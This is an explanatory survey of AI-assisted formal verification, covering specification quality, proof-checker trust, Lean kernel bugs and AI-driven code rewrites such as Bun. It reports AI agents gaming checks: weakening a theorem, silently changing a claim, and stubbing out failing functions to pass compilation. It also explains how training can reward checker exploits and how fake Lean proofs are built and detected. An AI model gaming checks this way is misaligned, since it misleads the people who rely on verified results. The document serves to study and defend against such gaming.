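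A standard describes what programs should do in general, which may differ from what a particular program does. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from SysMoBench, a benchmark in which language models write specifications of real distributed systems in the formal language TLA+. Its developers asked Claude to specify how Etcd, a widely used database, implements Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several servers consistent. Claude returned essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In another case, a model described ZooKeeper, a coordination service, as keeping every vote it received, while the real program overwrites a server's old vote with its new one. Across leading models, the specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on conformity to the real code.

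The textbook specification may be exactly right for a new program, but using it to verify existing software in place can produce a proof about a program that nobody runs. Standards also concentrate on valid input, while an attacker can send anything. The 156-byte archive was invalid, and standards often leave programmers to decide how to handle such files.

### The old program as its own specification

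A verified rewrite can take its specification from the program it replaces. The requirement is

new(*x*) = old(*x*) for every input *x*.

Nobody has to write down what the old program does, and since the requirement has the same form for every program, people can review it once and reuse it. Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on the fuzz-test proofs, tried this approach in *lf-lean*, a translation of the 1,276 formal statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean.

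A program called rocq-dove reads each Rocq statement and generates the theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. A model writes the Lean version, and another tool imports it into Rocq. The model must then prove in Rocq that the imported version is equivalent to the original. A grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the generated theorem, and adds no unsupported assumptions.

The difficult part was defining "equivalent". Two data types are equivalent if values can be converted from either type to the other and back without change. This test is too weak for logical statements because any two true statements pass it, since a proof of one can always be exchanged for a proof of the other. Under that definition, "True" would be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" if the compiler was correct. Rocq-dove therefore compares structure as well. If the original has the form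 *F*(*A*, *B*), the translation must have the form *F*′(*A*′, *B*′), where *A* is equivalent to *A*′, *B* is equivalent to *B*′, and *F* and *F*′ give equivalent results on equivalent inputs.

Models translated and verified 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without help. Six very hard statements blocked the other 33. Theorem's staff solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then completed the rest. The company estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years for the whole task, which would make the work more than 350 times as fast. The comparison leaves out the work of building rocq-dove, and textbook definitions are much tidier than production code. The result therefore supports reviewing one generator instead of 1,276 specifications more strongly than it supports any particular speed.

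Equivalence also preserves bugs. If a team replaced Bloch's binary search and had to prove the new version equivalent to the old one, the new version would have to throw the same exception on an array of 2³⁰ + 1 elements. If it used the safe midpoint formula instead, the proof would fail. The team could require equivalence only for arrays of up to 2³⁰ elements and write a separate specification for longer ones, but somebody would first have to recognise the exception as a bug. Even then, the bug may have to stay because other programs depend on it. Equivalence is therefore a good specification for keeping the switching cost *S* low, but it does little to improve the program.

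### Properties that suit every program

The no-crash theorems for 123 libraries avoid this problem because they don't depend on the behaviour of an old program. Such properties work well alongside stronger specifications because each can catch failures that the other misses. A no-crash theorem for lean-zip's archive reader, with a realistic limit on memory, would have been false, and trying to prove it should have led someone to the unchecked size field. The round-trip theorem rules out a decompressor that runs without crashing but returns the wrong data.

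### Intent in ordinary language

Most requests for software come in ordinary language, and even a short one can be ambiguous. "Remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what the program does the *intent gap*, and argues that AI should help turn requests into specifications that a computer can check.

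For a user who wants the second result, Lahiri offers two conditions:

- every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input;
- every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result.

These two conditions settle the ambiguity, but they still allow [4, 3, 1, 1], because neither restricts the order of the result or prevents repeated numbers. The user would surely object to this result, but might never have thought to rule it out.

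TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, asks the user about such cases. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and shows the user one possible output at a time. For example, some candidates return [2, 2] as the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. If the user rejects this output, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark tasks, but answering yes or no to an example is easier than reading logic.

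The method depends on a person thinking of the right case or a candidate program exposing it. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. If every candidate archive reader accepted the size field without checking it, TiCoder would have no disagreement to ask about.

### How well models write specifications

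The CLEVER benchmark has 161 problems that test whether a model can turn a short description of a function into a Lean specification, and then write a program and prove that it meets a specification. Each problem has a human-written reference specification. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on CLEVER and measured the quality of the agents' specifications in two ways.

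A specification is *accepted* if the agent can prove it equivalent to the reference. With *P* for the agent's specification and *Q* for the reference, the theorem is

for every function *f*: (*P*(*f*, *x*) for all *x*) ⇔ (*Q*(*f*, *x*) for all *x*).

A specification is *equivalent* to the reference if the same functions satisfy both. Lean checks the proof of equivalence, so this test is automatic. A specification is *valid* if it is a reasonable reading of the description, even if it differs from the reference. The agents judged validity themselves while attempting the equivalence proof, and Sosso and colleagues inspected the judgments of the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6.

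| Claude's specifications, best of three prompts | All 161 problems | 80 problems with a sound reference |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 159 (98.8%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| Accepted | 67 (41.6%) | 65 (81.3%) |

The two figures people are most likely to quote, 98.8% and 81.3%, refer to different sets of problems. The fair comparison uses the 80 problems with a sound reference, where 97.5% of Claude's answers were valid and 81.3% were accepted. Claude failed on two of those problems, and on 13 others its answer was valid but followed a different, defensible reading of the problem. The readings differed most often over inputs at the edge of what the function should handle.

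The other 81 problems had faults in the benchmark itself. In 80 of them, the human-written reference was arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. In 21 problems, the reference misinterpreted the description. In 48, it contained a mistake in the Lean notation. The most common such mistake, found in 15 problems, was an "and" where the specification needed "if … then". Suppose a function should return the largest element of a list if the list isn't empty. Written with "and", the specification requires the list to be non-empty and the result to be its largest element. On an empty list this is false whatever the function returns, so no program can meet the specification.

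The automatic test can also pass despite such mistakes. If no function satisfies *P* and none satisfies *Q*, both sides of the equivalence are false, so the theorem is true. Claude proved two such equivalences. More often, a faulty reference was too weak. Claude wrote programs and proved them correct against 34 of the faulty references, so a successful proof did not reveal the fault.

Claude rarely made notation mistakes in its own specifications, but it sometimes left out a condition. Instructions and examples reduced the number of faulty specifications from 10 to 2. The number that matched a reference also fell slightly, from 59 to 56, because Claude chose other defensible readings more often.

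These are good results for single functions with a clear description, but they don't carry over easily to larger software, as the SWE-Proof audit of Claude's specifications for Python projects showed. Tolmach and Klaus cite another study in which an agent got 89.5% of its Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

### Proofcraft's warning

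June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may get a false sense of security when AI writes the specifications, according to Inc. Russia. The risk is greatest when the same system writes both the specification and the proof, because weakening the theorem is often the easiest way to finish the proof. In the CertiRocq project, an agent weakened the theorem by setting the compiled program's step budget to zero.

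A model can also silently change a claim without any obstacle in the proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe a FaithformBench test in which a model had to translate the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 · 5 = 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never true, and the false claim becomes provable. FaithformBench found silent changes of this kind in every specialised translation model it tested.

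Inc. Russia also quotes Will Wilson, whose company Antithesis sells software testing. He complains that Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more defects in the verified code. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but his account fits what happened with lean-zip.

The CLEVER results complicate the warning, because people wrote the 80 faulty references. An unchecked specification is risky whoever wrote it. The useful question is how to check a specification without an authoritative version to compare it with, since, as Lahiri notes, only the user knows what the user intended.

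### Ways to audit a specification

The simplest checks examine only the text. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes one for Dafny, under which a function must have at least one condition on its result that mentions a definition from the separate specification. This catches a program whose proof establishes no particular property, but it misses a definition that is always true, such as one that accepts every number.

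Examples can catch a specification that is too strict. In *VERINA* (2025), another Lean benchmark, a model wrote a precondition requiring a number *k* to be smaller than the number of distinct elements in a list. The two were equal in a valid test case, so the precondition was too strict.

To find a specification that is too weak, one can take a correct output, alter it, and see whether the specification still accepts it. Lahiri gives a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3], and four altered answers give the following results:

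| Altered answer | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 2] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 3, 4] | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects |

The correction replaces "if an element is in the result, it is in both lists" with "if and only if". GPT-4's version catches two of these four mistakes, and the corrected version catches all four. These counts depend on which mistakes the tester tries. DeepMind's test with two old libsignal bugs applied the same idea on a larger scale.

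Comparing two specifications written independently can reveal errors that neither author suspected. Sosso and colleagues found most of CLEVER's faulty references this way. At least one of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 also identified the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 problems that Claude's runs had flagged. Agreement is weaker evidence when the two authors could have made the same mistake, as related models might. The comparison should also include at least one program that provably meets each specification, to rule out the empty equivalences.

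To check whether a specification matches existing code, Tolmach and Klaus recommend differential fuzzing, which runs the formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs and compares the results. This would have a good chance of exposing ZooKeeper's missing vote updates. They are more sceptical of using language models as judges, citing a study of Verus specifications in which such judges missed a quarter of the failures.

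People still have to read what remains, so it helps to keep it small. According to Lahiri, one property that an entire module must preserve can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions. rocq-dove needed only one review for the whole textbook, and the experts who reviewed AlphaProof Code's specifications left most of the proof to Lean.

Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply, shows what such a review involves. Its developers used Lean to prove that a slow reference verifier accepts only claims covered by their security theorem. A faster C++ verifier, meant for daily use, agreed with it on every test. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the developers don't promise that the research paper, the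 Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to read the Lean statements to check this, and the developers supply an interactive visualizer to help.

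## What a checked proof still takes on trust

Even if people have read a specification line by line and agree that it describes what they want, and a proof checker accepts a proof that a program meets it, the program can still fail if anything else in the trusted base is wrong, from the kernel that checked the proof to the chip that runs the code. Such flaws mattered less when people wrote the proofs, because someone who spends years on a proof normally wants it to be valid. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted may produce anything that passes the checker, whether or not it is valid.

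### From the kernel to the chip

Lean's kernel works out the type of every expression, decides when two expressions are equal by definition, and processes the definitions of new data types, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains. A mistake in any of these tasks can let through a proof of a false theorem, as happened in July 2026.

A proof can also rely on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three of them are standard. Authors can add others, and a single contradictory axiom is enough to prove anything. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company got Lean to accept a very short "proof" of the theorem this way. Lean's command `native_decide` runs a compiled program and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom. The company combined it with a faulty function that cuts a slice out of a text *s*. For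 a one-byte slice at an astronomically large position *p*, the function's logical definition gives the empty text, but the compiled function returned all of *s*:

slice(*s*, *p*) = "" (by definition),
slice(*s*, *p*) = *s* (by running the compiled code).

Together these make *s* equal to the empty text. If *s* contains anything, that is a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from it. The kernel worked correctly here, and Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms shows the extra axiom.

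The same fault could cause harm without an extra axiom. A proof that a program is correct uses the logical definition of the slicing function, but users run the compiled version. A program that took such a slice would get the wrong text despite its proof, and the list of axioms would look normal. Proofs about C or Rust source code also depend on a compiler, and Csmith found 281 bugs in GCC and LLVM.

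Compiled programs also rely on a runtime library for basic tasks such as reserving memory. Claude's tests of lean-zip exposed an overflow in Lean's runtime that could make a program write outside its memory, regardless of what its author had proved about it.

A proof about a binary, like the one for libsignal, does not rely on the compiler being correct, but it assumes that the processor and memory behave as the proof's hardware model describes. In a typical model, a stored value changes only when something writes to it. Rowhammer attacks break this assumption by reading some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows.

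Some properties are missing from the model altogether. If it describes only inputs and results, nobody can use it to prove how long a program takes. Suppose a program checks a secret code of 16 bytes by comparing it with the user's guess one byte at a time, and stops at the first difference. It returns the right answer for every guess, so someone can prove it correct. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first byte is right. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the bytes one by one, with at most

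256 × 16 = 4,096

guesses instead of up to 256¹⁶, which is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. To rule this out, someone has to add timing to the model and prove a separate theorem.

### Why AI authors strain the trusted base

When proofs were short enough to read, mathematicians could follow the argument themselves and use the kernel as a second check. With AI-written proofs of millions of lines, the kernel is often the only check. A small exploit is easy to find in a small file, but *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager*, a LessWrong forum post, warns that language models can easily produce 100 million lines to hide one in.

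Training can also reward exploits. DeepSeek's procedure, for example, compares 32 attempts at the same theorem. Suppose the theorem is false, so every honest attempt fails, but one attempt gets through because of a flaw in the checker. The average reward is then 1/32, and the successful attempt receives a signal of

1 − 1/32 = +31/32,

while each honest attempt receives −1/32. The model becomes more likely to use the exploit again. The first success can be very unlikely and still happen. If one attempt in ten million hits a flaw, ten million independent attempts will hit one with probability

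1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

This calculation is for a hypothetical training run. The LessWrong post says it is unclear whether any of the Lean bugs that OpenAI reported in 2026 were found this way or whether people found them all by looking for them.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance and without any `sorry`. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

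de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by listing the ways to build its values. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This type is nested, because trees appear inside another type, the list. To process it, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that stands in for "list of trees". If the outer type had a parameter that its values never used, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type before the kernel had checked it. An author could put an expression there that broke the rules of the logic, and use it to prove a contradiction.

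Ordinary source code couldn't trigger the bug, because Lean's front end, which prepares source code for the kernel, checks the parameter too. An attacker had to use metaprogramming, which means writing code that builds definitions and can send them straight to the kernel. De Moura rejects suggestions to restrict metaprogramming because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel must catch bad definitions on its own.

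Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a record, nanoda didn't verify the name of the record's type. The disproof put an expression of this kind in the place the official kernel never inspected. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

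AI systems also helped find other kernel bugs that summer. According to release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the week before the Collatz report. After that report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find several more. De Moura reports that the developers have fixed all of these and that nanoda caught every one.

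Kumar's disproof was a demonstration and fooled nobody for long. According to a comment under the LessWrong post, he used it to promote his company, and anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell that it cheated. Max and Thomas, who wrote the post, have bet $256 on whether a better fake will appear within a year. It must be an AI-generated proof that passes Comparator, a tool for checking untrusted proofs, and experienced Lean programmers must take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Both expect more bugs and more cheating. Max, who has worked in security and formal methods, bets that such a fake will appear. Thomas, who reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative, bets that exploits are too brittle to survive being inspected in several ways. For example, when someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition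 reaches the kernel.

### Independent and verified kernels

The Collatz case shows that a second kernel can catch false proofs but adds little protection against mistakes it inherits from the first. The proof had to exploit two different bugs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. But another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

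Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, listed 36 of them on 28 November 2026, including variants of the same program. They are written in languages including Rust, Haskell, C# and COBOL. The test suite had 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, but the official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97. This is reassuring about known kinds of error, but the suite can't test how a checker handles a trick that nobody has thought of. Running a second checker also takes little time. On the Arena's standard measure of processor time, the official kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 34 minutes and nanoda does so in 16.

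Lawrence Paulson, who develops Isabelle, is sceptical of independent checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Lean has to store every proof in full so that other programs can check it, which he compares to towing a spare car that turns out not to start either. He would prefer a smaller kernel. Isabelle and the related HOL systems derive data types and recursive functions from a few basic principles, so a mistake in those derivations can't produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in, and the Collatz bug was in the code that handles them.

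Paulson is right that a small kernel has fewer places for bugs, although he acknowledges that Isabelle has had some. His objection to independent checkers looks weaker after Selsam's search, since nanoda rejected proofs that the official kernel would have accepted. But Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs, so nanoda has still not exposed a false proof that people believed. The two approaches can also work together. One of the Arena's checkers comes from a project by Joachim Breitner of Lean FRO to translate Lean's inductive types into simpler forms that a simpler, verified kernel could check.

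A verified kernel comes with a proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Candle is a verified version of the HOL Light proof assistant. The Lean checkers con-leche and con-ron also have such proofs. In the Arena, neither gave a wrong answer, though both declined some tests, which is the safe response to an unfamiliar feature. lean4lean is meant to be a verified kernel too, but its consistency proof doesn't yet cover inductive types. De Moura says finishing that part would have exposed the Collatz bug.

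Relying on a verified kernel still means trusting the compiler that builds it, the computer that runs it, and the program that checked its correctness proof. Proving that Lean's kernel will never accept a contradiction also requires an assumption from outside Lean's own rules, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency.

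### Inert exports, Comparator and SafeVerify

Lean source files can run arbitrary code while Lean reads them. A malicious file could change what the word `theorem` means, or write to the disk and replace Lean itself. A careful reviewer therefore runs the files once in a sandbox and exports the resulting definitions and proofs as plain data. The kernels then read this export in a separate process, where none of the author's code can run. This protects against the bug that Hulin found, which a malicious program could exploit only by sharing a process with the kernel. According to Lean (2026), it did not protect against the Collatz bug, because the attack was in the exported definition itself.

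Comparator uses such an export to compare a proof with a trusted file that contains only the intended statement. The proof passes if it establishes that exact statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. This exposes any definition an author has quietly changed, and it would also have exposed the extra axiom in the Trail of Bits proof. After the Collatz bug, Lean's developers made the online version run nanoda by default.

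SafeVerify does a similar job. In *Updates*, the developer gasstationmanager recommends keeping all theorem statements in a separate directory and running both tools against it, since many newcomers don't know how an AI-written proof that compiles can still mislead them. The developer's registry of AI-written proofs also lets experts sign off on the statements. In the *Zulip Chat Archive*, Lean users discuss using files that import only Mathlib as a fixed target for anyone who claims to have solved a problem.

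None of these tools can check whether the trusted statement means what people intended, or whether an author's written argument is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that an AI translation into Lean can pass every check without matching the written proof.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It concerns the zeta function, ζ. Apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on,

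ζ(*s*) = 0 ⇒ the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that this is too much for any person to take in. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof a day later. They and other mathematicians had dealt with each risk separately:

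1. **Compilation.** Dozens of people built the library independently, had no errors and obtained the same proof file, reports TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*.
2. **The statement.** It is identical to the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that Mathlib already contained, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Reviewers used two independent comparison tools to rule out an easier substitute.
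3. **Axioms.** Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.
4. **Malicious code.** The communities ran their checks on an inert export, as Mint (2026) reports.
5. **Kernel bugs.** They used Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and other checkers in different languages.

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that in Sutherland's own checks, nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. In the same checks, lean4lean accepted every file, but only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps that five files had reached. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also ran nanoda, which accepted 1,484,729 declarations.

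A false proof would have had to be accepted by all of these kernels, two of which have their own correctness proofs. A random hardware error would have had to affect many machines in the same way. This is very strong evidence that the theorem is true, even though few people yet understand why. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

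Software developers can use the same tools, but unlike Mathlib's users, they rarely have a statement that experts already agree on. A theorem is finished once the kernels accept it, but a verified program still has to run, so its users also depend on a compiler or a processor model, a runtime library and hardware, none of which can be tested by adding more proof checkers.

### Bugs in verified software

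When testers find a bug in verified software, it matters whether the program has broken a proved theorem or failed in some other way. In lean-zip and the binary search, the faults lay elsewhere:

| Fault | What had a proof | Where the fault was |
|---|---|---|
| lean-zip crashes on a 156-byte archive | Compression and decompression | A module without theorems |
| lean-zip can write outside its memory | Compression and decompression | Lean's runtime library |
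| Bentley's binary search overflows | The algorithm, on paper | The model of whole numbers |

These cases are too few to give a failure rate. Testing with Csmith found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert. This is better evidence, because comparing the output of different compilers on the same program could have exposed a violation of CompCert's theorem.

Will Wilson complains that Antithesis's own tests found flaws in its code after costly verification. His complaint is harder to judge because the account by Inc. Russia doesn't identify the flaws or the properties the proofs covered. If the flaws were outside those properties, the proofs were valid but covered less than the company needed. If the code broke a proved property, something in the trusted base was wrong, which would be much more serious for verification as a method. Wilson also says that proofs don't protect against hardware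 failures or users' mistakes, which suggests that at least part of his criticism is about what proofs cover.

A crash harms the company's customers equally in either case, so developers still need to test verified software. They can concentrate on the parts the theorems don't cover, such as lean-zip's archive reader.

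## Replacing a running system with a verified one

A program with a valid proof replaces nothing until people run it in place of the old one. Suppose a company's servers use the C library zlib and the company wants to switch to lean-zip, the verified conversion. Its engineers would have to take roughly these steps:

1. Find out what other programs expect of zlib beyond the documented format. Two correct compressors can turn the same data into different bytes, so a tool that recognises files by a checksum of the compressed version would stop recognising them.
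2. Make the new library fast enough.
3. Connect it to existing programs. Someone has to write code that passes data between C and Lean, and that code has no proof.
4. Certify the product again, if the law or a customer requires it.
5. Run both libraries on the same live data and compare the results.
6. Switch a few servers first and then the rest, keeping the old library ready in case something fails.
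7. Repair the proof whenever a change to the code or the tools breaks it.

The round-trip theorem gives the engineers more confidence in step 5, but it doesn't help with the checksums, the speed or the certification.

Verified programs are usually somewhat slower than unverified ones. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that programmers speed up software by writing special code for common cases. Each case needs its own proof, so verification teams stop when the speed is good enough. seL4's proved shortcut for passing messages takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified microkernel. Certifying verified code is also a slow process, because standards such as DO-178, for aircraft software, prescribe a development process that a proof doesn't automatically satisfy. In 2017, years after CompCert had its proof, people were still working to qualify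 it for aviation.

Running both versions side by side gives evidence that one can quantify. If they differ on a share *p* of real inputs, the chance of seeing no difference in *n* random ones is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. A million matching requests therefore suggest that fewer than about 3 in a million differ. A service that handles a million requests a second could still return three different answers every second, and an attacker will choose inputs that ordinary users never send.

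### Bun: half a million lines in eleven days

Many teams now rewrite software with AI and rely on tests alone. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, ported it from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Zig requires programmers to free memory themselves, which had caused many leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler catches many memory mistakes.

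Rewrites by hand tend to take longer than planned. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can grow to two years or more because colleagues keep adding features to the old version. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig by hand.

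Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, and two others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons it was wrong. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. At one point they took the instruction to make everything compile too literally and replaced failing functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. The run cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and supplied an unreleased model, so the company has an interest in a favorable account of the project.

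Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. They make more than a million individual checks on each main platform. Sumner merged the port once they all passed, without skipping or deleting any. Users and developers have since found 19 regressions, all now fixed. Three of them show what the tests missed:

- In Zig, an assertion runs its contents in every build. The similar-looking Rust command disappears from release builds, and one such assertion also added a file to a list. Debug builds worked, but in release builds live reloading sometimes failed.
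- When a text in a two-byte encoding had an odd number of bytes, the Zig code ignored the last one. The Rust code crashed.
- A placeholder value of 64 stood where the original used 2,048, as the size of each overflow block in a list of file names.

The third mistake reduced the number of names that Bun could store from about 8.4 million to 270,272. The figures fit a main list of 8,192 names with 4,095 overflow blocks:

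8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752,
8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272.

Real projects exceeded the lower limit, but apparently no test did. A proof that the two release builds behave identically would have exposed all three mistakes. But the proof would have needed formal models of Zig, Rust and the large C++ libraries inside Bun, and the new version would have had to keep the 128 old bugs that it fixes.

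Porting Bun to Rust did provide a weaker guarantee. Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors, as long as the code in `unsafe` blocks, where programmers bypass its rules, is correct. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in such blocks, many of which call C or C++.

Sumner's team released the port first to a test channel and then, on 17 June, in Claude Code. Sumner says that the program started 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code in July and confirmed that it contained the Rust version, which still had no general release.

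### MirrorCode and the limits of tests

The Bun agents could read the old program, but agents in the *MirrorCode* benchmark have to rebuild a whole program without its source code. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the benchmark with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and compression tools. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of which the agent never sees.

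The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led at the launch with 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. The 19-day run cost $2,600. Clark (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 solved another task in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR estimated that this task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, mostly on simpler programs.

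Hidden tests matter because agents can learn to satisfy the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this by giving agents tests that use each feature separately, then grading the program on hidden tests that combine features. An agent can pass the visible tests and still miss what the user wanted. But hidden tests also cover only some of the possible inputs. Passing MirrorCode shows only that two programs agree on the inputs tested, and Bun's regressions show how much a far larger set of checks can miss.

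### TRACTOR and the Great Refactor

Public initiatives would apply this kind of translation to old C code, where memory errors do the most damage. DARPA's TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) programme aims to produce Rust of the quality that a skilled programmer would write, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR*. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results. Barrett-Wilt (2025), in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, reports a $5 million award to a team from four universities. Galois leads another team, and Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* explains that existing tools aren't enough because translators with fixed rules produce verbose Rust full of `unsafe` code, while language models on their own produce compiler errors and invented behaviour.

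TRACTOR was still developing its methods in 2026. In a keynote, Wallach (2026) still described fully rewriting old C software in Rust as too expensive. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR* that August, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) presented Intel's work on testing at scale whether a translation behaves like the original. No overall evaluation of the programme appears to be public yet. Judging by Bun, Wallach's view on cost may already be out of date for some programs, but few old C programs have a million checks that work in any language.

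The Great Refactor, a 2025 proposal from the American think tank Institute for Progress, would fund a similar effort for critical open-source libraries. It is a plan, so it provides no evidence yet of how well translated libraries work in practice.

Neither effort has to prove that the new program is correct. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* argues that verifiable translation should be the next step after TRACTOR.

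### HACMS: a helicopter under attack

DARPA's HACMS programme put verified parts into existing vehicles and paid professional attackers, the "red team", to try to break in. The aircraft researchers worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. The red team had the source code and documentation, and six weeks for each of the first three assessments below.

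| Stage | What the red team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any changes, 2013 | Attacked both aircraft | Took over the quadcopter in flight; could have crashed or diverted the helicopter |
| After phase 1 | Attacked the quadcopter by radio | Found no way in |
| After phase 2 | Started with full control of the Linux system on board both aircraft | Destroyed the quadcopter's camera software but could not affect flight |
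| February 2017 | Attacked the helicopter in flight with rogue camera software and an infected USB stick | Disabled some subsystems; the flight continued safely |

In phase 1 the team rebuilt much of the quadcopter's software in about 80,000 lines of what it called high-assurance code and used a new processor board. It proved that the code was memory-safe and that the code dropped every message without valid authentication. The new version lacked some features, including about a fifth of the satellite-guided navigation.

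A complete rewrite was not feasible for the helicopter. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, changed the helicopter's mission computer in stages. That computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera, while a separate computer controls the aircraft's flight.

1. They moved the whole Linux-based system, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself.
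2. They split the system into several virtual machines, and allowed only the messages between them that the mission needed.
3. They rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management parts to run directly on seL4, using a language that rules out memory errors. The camera software stayed in Linux.
4. They assessed the security of the whole from the guarantees for each part.

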